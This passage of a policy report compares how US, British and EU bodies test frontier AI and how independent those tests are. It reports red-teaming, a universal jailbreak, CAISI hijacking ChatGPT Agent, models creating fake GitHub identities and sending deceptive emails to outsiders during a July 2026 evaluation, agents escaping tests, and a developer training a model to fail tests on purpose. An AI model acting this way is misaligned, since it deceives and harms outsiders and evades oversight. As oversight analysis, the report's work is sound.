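Munro ran a consultancy. The International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies fund, organised the experts who later extended the method. In *Industry Writing Its Own Rules* (2018), the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe examined 12 pesticide assessment methods, including this one. It concluded that industry had developed or promoted 11 of them, and objected that scientists with industry ties had sat on the official panels that considered them.

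A 2016 joint expert review by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the World Health Organization was more favourable. It supported the method for screening and proposed improvements. EFSA's 2019 guidance excludes several kinds of substance, including metals, proteins and some potent carcinogens, as well as any substance for which EU law already requires toxicity data, such as the active ingredient of a pesticide. The method can still be used for traces and breakdown products, which are a large category.

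PAN Europe's count helps show who promoted the method, but not how often the method passes a harmful chemical. The official reviews did examine the science. Their weakness is that relatively few people know the method well, and some of those who do helped to develop or promote it, which was PAN Europe's complaint about an earlier EFSA working group.

Outsiders can check this rule more easily than they can check CBEST, because Munro published the data behind the thresholds. They could also take chemicals that got full toxicity tests after 1996 and count how many needed a limit below the threshold for their class. About one in 20 would support EFSA, whoever wrote the method, while one in five would give PAN Europe a strong case.

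### What the two better cases share

HEI splits its core costs between government and industry and publishes everything. Under CBEST, a British bank hires its own testers and the public never learns the results. So neither joint funding nor full publication, the features people usually ask about first, can explain both schemes' records on independence.

| | HEI's reanalysis | CBEST | Banks' capital models |
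|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | A university team that HEI's panel chose | An accredited company that the bank hires | The bank |
| Who receives a bad result | Everyone | The regulator | The supervisor, if it notices |
| What a good result is worth to the firm | A weaker case for regulation | Fewer repairs | A lower capital requirement |

In both schemes, someone outside the tested industry does the work, and the industry can't easily stop a bad result from reaching people with the power to act on it. That isn't enough by itself. Outside laboratories also tested Europe's cars, but they had to follow a fixed procedure, and the freedom to depart from it is probably what the fuel test lacked most. Krewski's team could try assumptions that the original researchers hadn't considered, and CBEST's attackers can look for a route into the bank that nobody there has thought of.

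Two cases can't prove that any of these features caused the success, particularly when they were chosen for their good reputations. Other schemes may have had the same features and failed. The size of the stakes could be the real explanation, because a bank saves far more by skewing its capital models than by hiding a weak password. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, look to finance, public health and science for ways to organise the checking of AI. Anyone borrowing from such models should first look for schemes that copied them and failed.

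## How do the US and British governments and AI companies develop tests of frontier models?

The American and British governments both have offices that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often before the public can use them. Government staff write and run many of these evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. They therefore depend less on the developers' own figures than bank supervisors did on the banks' estimates. But the developers own the models and mostly decide whether to hand them over.

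The US now has three overlapping arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards body NIST, tests models under agreements with five developers. A June 2026 executive order added a secret test of models' hacking ability. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to check their own safeguards and hire outside auditors. Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute.

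| Arrangement | Who writes the method | Who runs the test | Who can refuse | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with some joint research | CAISI and other agencies | The developer | Announcements and a few reports |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials write the test, and design the procedure around it with developers | Officials | The developer, at least formally | The order, but not the test or the procedure |
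| White House accord | Each company | The company's staff, then an auditor it hires | The company | The accord and plans for safety controls |
| British institute | The institute | The institute | The developer | Software, research and some results |

### Forty evaluations, few of them public

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government staff examine models before and after release. Any improvements developers make as a result are voluntary.

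By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. An ordinary model may refuse to help someone break into a computer, so the tester can't learn whether it is able to. With the modified version, the tester can see what a criminal might achieve after getting round the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI runs, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

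Few outsiders get this much access, but the results are seldom made public. NIST's announcement gives no findings from the 40 evaluations. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has still published some results. In late 2024 it and the British institute released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation, and the report is weak evidence of how CAISI would handle unfavorable findings about an American partner.

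The commerce secretary has given CAISI a second job as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, joint research and best practice in commercial AI. The two jobs support each other up to a point, because engineers who trust CAISI will explain how their model works, which helps its testers find more. But CAISI has a reason not to embarrass firms, because it needs them to keep taking part, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to submit its next model. Ayres and Braithwaite warned about this risk of close cooperation.

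There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding. A government inspector could check for this by comparing what CAISI told developers about their models with what the developers then told the public. British regulators can similarly compare the drafts of a CBEST report on a bank's cyber defences.

### A secret test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs the Treasury and the departments of defence and homeland security to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Other officials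 advise the director. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to strengthen their defences before attackers get the same model. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

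The number of attempts a model gets at each task can determine whether it is covered by the review. Suppose the officials set 50 hacking tasks and treat a model as covered if it solves at least 25. One model has a one-in-five chance of solving each of 40 tasks on any given attempt, and no chance of solving the other ten. With one attempt per task, it would solve about 8 and not be covered. With ten attempts per task, its chance of solving each of the 40 at least once would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so it would solve about 36 and be covered.

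Allowing ten attempts is defensible because real attackers can often try again, and so is allowing only one, because a failed attempt may alert the target. Only people with a security clearance can know whether the NSA chose sensibly.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Three departments actually develop the measuring process together, but the order does leave the decision to the director. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards as a third party, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

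This would probably catch technical errors, though it would take time. It would help less with disagreements over priorities, since the centres Liu names rely heavily on funding from the defence department, which includes the NSA. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at hacking is useful for both. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president issued a memorandum three days after the order, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government therefore examines these models partly as a future customer.

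### The framework that companies saw and the public didn't

The order gave officials 60 days to design the procedure "with AI developers", which makes this part of the scheme co-development. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the procedure. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using the framework. The next day officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those at the meeting agreed to it.

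The public knows about the US framework only through leaks. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but someone familiar with the briefing said that it defined neither condition clearly. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, will then review it in a secure environment that records who uses it. The developer's employees may lose some access during the review.

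Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be outside the framework. This could help their makers by sparing them a month's delay, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, though officials can download and test those without permission.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and included the Consumer Federation of America. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' position and "enable regulatory capture". The first concern is consistent with Stigler's account of regulation,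 because a company that knows the test in advance has an advantage over a rival that doesn't. The letter does not show that the companies won any particular change to the framework, and outsiders cannot check without the text.

Companies are formally free to refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers do so, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. By comparison, CBEST's testers get about 14 weeks to attack a single bank. Refusing may be difficult in practice, however. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities, which gives its competitors a good reason to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Nolan that the result was a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic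 member of Congress who wants a civilian agency to take over the testing, also criticised the secrecy.

### How much secrecy does the test need?

Publishing the hacking tasks themselves would be a mistake because developers could train their models on them, so that a high score measured memory rather than skill. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could instead train its model to fail those tasks. Some tasks might also reveal weaknesses in software still in use, or techniques useful to attackers. Michael Barr made a related argument about the Federal Reserve's stress tests when he predicted that banks would game a published model.

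A company couldn't train a model to exploit most of what the White House withheld, such as the definition of a trusted partner or the list of agencies that take part. The Bank of England publishes its guide to CBEST while keeping each bank's results confidential. The 28 organisations accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold parts of the American framework, and asked mainly for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. Liu similarly wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners while the hacking test stays classified.

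The White House could also publish some results each year without much risk, such as how many models developers submitted, how many the NSA director designated and how many the developers changed before release. If the last number were always zero, outsiders would have reason to doubt either the test or the officials' influence over developers. A low number could also mean that the models were safe, so officials would need to explain it.

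### Six companies and a two-page accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is broader than the executive order. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

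*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Some reports of the later deadlines name SpaceX instead of xAI. Both names refer to the same participant, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but according to accounts from the day of the signing, Musk signed for xAI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but isn't one of the six signatories.

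The companies made four commitments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
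- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The wording about break-ins reflects recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happens, legislators will start from standards that the companies wrote, much as the security goals given to banks' suppliers began as the banks' own checklist.

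The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that he was too pessimistic. He also expected the companies to police each other. They do have commercial reasons to expose a competitor's failings, just as derivatives dealers have reasons to notice when their trading partners post too little margin. But OpenAI's engineers can't inspect an unreleased Google model the way a dealer can calculate the margin for itself.

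The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*. A firm that helped to design a company's controls could later audit them. An auditor could also agree to examine only a few of the controls, and customers might mistake a clean report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does have these gaps. Its four commitments include nothing like CBEST's rules on the accreditation of testers and manipulation by the bank.

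### Auditors first, standards later

The accord had no dates, so the government's AI task force agreed dates with the companies in early December. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The White House then published the commitments, which *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists as follows.

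| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is keeping its commitments |

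*Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds that the plans should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. The companies must also publish a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.

Each company can therefore hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. The order may not matter much, since an audit takes time to prepare and an experienced auditor could help to spot a weak standard early. The larger problem is that each company sets its own standard. Suppose one developer requires staff to investigate any sign of a break-in within an hour, and another allows a week. Both could receive a favourable audit, even though a runaway model could do damage for seven days before the second developer's staff had to investigate. Veritas likewise let banks choose what to measure.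 The accord also sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

A bad result goes first to the company's own board committee. This is better than leaving it with the engineers who built the model, because directors can delay a release and may be personally embarrassed if they ignore a warning. But directors also answer to shareholders, who benefit from an early release. None of the five commitments requires a company to give the auditor's findings to the government or publish them.

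The companies can fairly reply that the arrangement is quick. All six should have an auditor within three months of signing the accord, whereas the FAA took more than 20 years to act on advice to update its rule on aircraft safety assessments. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start. It would be a better one if the companies published their minimum standards in January, so that outsiders could see whether each had chosen an hour or a week.

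### How the British institute builds its tests

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it needs developers' consent to test a model before release, and it has never offered to certify models as safe. Its staff write most of their own evaluations, often with specialists from government, universities or private companies.

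They use several kinds of test. The simplest is an automated set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In others, testers give a model tools, such as a web browser and a computer terminal, and measure how far it gets with a long task. In red-teaming, experts try to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. The institute also runs studies of human "uplift", which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

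A hypothetical example shows why uplift studies are expensive. Forty volunteers without laboratory training try to write a workable plan for a harmless biology procedure. Twenty can use only the internet, and 5 of them succeed. The other twenty can also use the model, and 12 succeed. The model appears to raise the success rate by 35 percentage points, from 25% to 60%, but with so few volunteers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points to about 64. Halving that range would take four times as many volunteers, and the developer might release another model before the study finished.

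The institute publishes much of its method. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers, so a university can replace one part and see whether the result changes. The institute keeps its most sensitive biological and cyber tasks private, which makes its software easier for outsiders to check than its findings. The same is true of the Veritas Toolkit, but in the British evaluations someone other than the tested firm chooses the tasks and the measure.

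It also publishes general results. In December 2025 it reported on trends across more than 30 models. It said its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system they tried. But the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse had grown from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

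### An exercise with OpenAI

OpenAI worked closely with both institutes in 2025. From May, the British team attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. ChatGPT Agent was a version of the chatbot that could operate a computer and browse the web for its user. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model with some protections removed, and details of its internal policies. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations, and switch individual safeguards on and off to find out which one had failed.

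The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and extra training for the classifiers that detect forbidden content. The testers then attacked again to see whether the changes had worked.

CAISI separately examined the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The attack, which succeeded about half the time, could have let a criminal control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

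Most of these details come from OpenAI's own account of September 2025, and a company has little reason to publicise an exercise that went badly. Still, the flaws were specific and OpenAI at first misjudged them, so the testers' work was clearly useful. As in CBEST, the testers were free to look for a route nobody had anticipated.

Cooperation was also easy in this case because OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws and could fix them quickly. A finding that a model could help someone build a weapon, with no reliable way to prevent it, might force a company to delay a lucrative release. Successful red-teaming is therefore limited evidence of how a developer would respond to such a finding. Bank capital models had the same problem, because supervisors' adverse findings were expensive for the bank.

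### When the tested models attacked outsiders

The institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 were a harder test of its willingness to publish. During them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

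The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test what a model can do, but it also made the episode possible, so the episode doesn't show how often the models would act this way in normal use. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but that isn't good evidence that it is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

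The institute named both models and gave the count for each, although publishing this was awkward for two developers whose cooperation it needs. It was also awkward for the institute, because its own test had harmed outsiders. The disclosure is better evidence of independence than the exercise with OpenAI, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents of their own, which made the news less damaging to them. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

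## Who wrote the European code of practice and standards for general-purpose AI?

AI developers can refuse tests by the American and British governments, but since August 2026 they have risked a fine if they refuse the European Commission's. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to run their own evaluations. As El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, the Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools" but gives little guidance on what a proper evaluation involves.

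Experts chosen by the Commission wrote the code of practice, which supplies the details for general-purpose models. They published every draft, so outsiders can compare the changes with what companies had asked for. A committee with many company members is writing the technical standards for AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them are named on the chapter that covers evaluations (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

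Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups then discussed the drafts. Developers also had separate workshops, including one on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. This gave them the kind of early access that, in Lall's view, helped large banks shape Basel II.

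The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They released the second draft five weeks after the first. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they acknowledged that the short time had limited them mainly to clarifying and adding detail. A third draft came in March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

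### Three provisions, from first draft to final text

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | What companies or their lobbyists wanted | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, as appropriate | Make it optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of risks that every company must assess | Make it optional | Off that list |
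| Harmful manipulation | On the list | Take it off | On the list |

The provision on outside evaluation became firmer, although companies had fought it. The first draft left open who would count as a suitable evaluator, and the drafters asked readers how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. The second draft added that evaluators should, on request, get enough time, computing power and engineering support, and "non-restrictive" access to the model. The same day, the trade association CCIA complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that lawmakers had already rejected compulsory outside assessment.

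Lobby papers in the German parliament's register made similar objections. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned that outside assessment could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that developers normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict conditions. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, said in its entry in the same register that the code should require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

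*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another lobby paper, proposed that the code encourage, but not require, outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed new risks, the developer lacked expertise of its own, and qualified assessors were available. It also based a legal argument on the Act's preamble, which allows either internal or external testing. The companies complained that experts were making the law stricter than legislators had intended. The cities that sued over car emissions had made the opposite complaint, that officials were loosening a law.

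According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions closely match two of the lobby paper's three conditions. The lobbyists may have been repeating exceptions that the experts had already proposed, so the match doesn't prove influence. The third condition, which the final text leaves out, was the most valuable to large developers because they employ many evaluators and could nearly always have claimed enough expertise.

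The first exception could still become large. In a hypothetical example, a developer treats two models as similarly safe if their scores on a test of dangerous biology knowledge are within 3 points of each other. Outsiders evaluate one model, and each of the next five scores 3 points higher than the last. If the developer may compare each model with its predecessor, none of the five needs an outside evaluation, even though the fifth scores 15 points higher than the model outsiders evaluated. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the one outsiders evaluated.

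Google and Microsoft both asked the experts to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to a list of optional risks, and the third draft did so. The final text also left it off the short list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess, though developers must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. A reasonable argument for the change is that discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses a model, and the Act has separate rules for such uses. But the change also gives developers more say in whether to test for discrimination at all.

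*Key Considerations* argued in much the same way that harmful manipulation depends on the finished product and is hard to measure in the model alone. This time the experts weren't persuaded. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

These three provisions aren't a representative sample of the code. Copyright was probably more contested. A non-profit representative who followed the talks said that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft replaced several firm copyright duties with requirements to make "reasonable efforts".

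### The charge of privileged access

That remark comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl in April 2025. Drawing on interviews and confidential lobby papers, the two groups accused the Commission of giving technology companies far better access than anyone else. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half, were American, while about 350 other organisations had no access to them.

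For the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings, participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops, but the groups' sources said it never did. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials reportedly told them to expect only minor changes.

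In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) added that a few leading American companies were getting one-to-one meetings and an exclusive look at the latest version. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaign groups had also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of these, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups interviewed, said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Insiders said the consultants' work included summarising written comments for the drafters, which could influence the text even though the consultants had no vote.

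A Commission spokesperson denied the charge, saying that no one received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers. When the final code came out, EU officials also rejected claims that industry pressure had watered it down, Dawn reported. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Their statement addresses doubts about who wrote the code, but not the complaint about who had access to them.

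Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a stronger defence, telling the campaign groups that the process could be seen as a compromise. The Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all, and the developers got direct access in return. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. That was true, but a thousand people who can't speak may have less influence than 30 companies in a room with the drafters. Wagner's account of air pollution rules suggests another problem, that small organisations can't keep up with long documents and short deadlines. The third draft, published in March, had 16 commitments on safety and security for the most advanced models, and participants had until 30 March to comment.

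Access shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence the code. Young found with the Basel Committee that lobbyists with good access can still fail, and the lobbying over manipulation failed too. Changes to the text are better evidence of influence, particularly on discrimination, where Google and Microsoft used identical wording to request a change that the experts then made. This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most cases do, because the industry acted deliberately and the text then changed in its favour. However, the experts may have made the change because they found the argument convincing, rather than because of the pressure.

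### Who signed, and what the Commission has done since

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, recommended the final code to developers, calling it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to ASIS International. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

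Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta, which did not sign, must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. If it takes up questions such as how alike two models must be to count as "similarly safe", developers will help to settle them without the hundreds of other organisations that commented on the drafts.

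On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). This is a small team to check the claims of several of the world's richest companies, even if only a few models are advanced enough to need evaluations.

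The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered subjects including outside evaluation, which companies had tried to make optional.

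Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the Act mainly concerns models that developers place on the EU market, but OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. All the steps reported so far have been requests for information, not fines. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warns that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. Bank supervisors had the same problem when they relied on banks' own estimates of risk, although they had records of who later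 defaulted.

### The standards committee

The Act uses harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these standards as sets of operational rules that European standards bodies establish. The Commission requests a standard and, if satisfied with the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

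Suppose a standard requires a company to test its hiring software on 1,000 past applications and compare the error rates for men and women. A company that does this is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. An inspector who thinks 1,000 applications is too few has to challenge the standard or prove the software breaks the law anyway. The code of practice doesn't create this presumption, but developers can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. People involved expect the code to influence that standard.

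Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. These bodies nominate experts to draft the standards, then vote on the result. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings, while a charity may have one person to cover all of AI policy.

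The count puts small European firms in the same group as Microsoft, and it doesn't show how anyone argued or what changed as a result. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that industry's role in setting standards "could dilute" the Act's constraints on AI agents. Testing that prediction would require the successive drafts, but the committee's working papers aren't public. Outsiders can usually comment on a draft only late in the process, through their national standards body. The Commission's experts, by contrast, published a first draft full of open questions.

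### When a late standard delays the law

In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law, postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

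Companies can fairly say they need to know how a regulator will judge a system before they build it. But postponing the law because a standard is late gives a company that dislikes the law less reason to help finish the standard. There is no evidence that company experts slowed the committee down on purpose, and standards often take years even when everyone wants them. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Omnibus proposals with large technology companies' lobbying positions. As with the code, a match would show that companies got what they wanted, but not that they caused it.

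The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, with the same presumption of conformity, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. The Commission would have needed technical staff to write them, though, and authorities are often short of such staff.

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | A committee with a majority from companies and consultancies |
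| What outsiders can see | Every draft, but not the developers' workshops | Usually a late draft, but not the working papers |
| Speed | About nine months, ten weeks late | Requested in 2023 and late enough for the EU to postpone the law |
| Legal effect | One way to show compliance | A presumption of compliance |
| If the text is inadequate | The Commission can reject it and write common rules | The Commission can withhold recognition and write common specifications |

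The code was written more openly and quickly than the standards, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because JTC 21 has to cover many kinds of product and get agreement from dozens of national bodies. Harmonised standards have stronger legal effect, even though outsiders know less about how the committee writes them.

The Commission has the formal power to overrule both groups of drafters, but in 2025 it also needed developers to sign the code. One civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" without their signatures, and thought officials would concede just enough to get them. At the time, the Commission couldn't fine anyone. Now it can, so a developer's threat not to sign should count for less when the AI Office next revises the code, provided the office has enough staff to check companies that choose their own way to comply.

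## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI?

The European code and the White House accord both depend on outside evaluators, organisations that test models or safety practices and are neither the developer nor the government. One of the best known is METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In 2026 METR published several conclusions that developers had reason to dislike. But the developers decided what its staff could examine, and in the most important case Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

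### From invitation to publication

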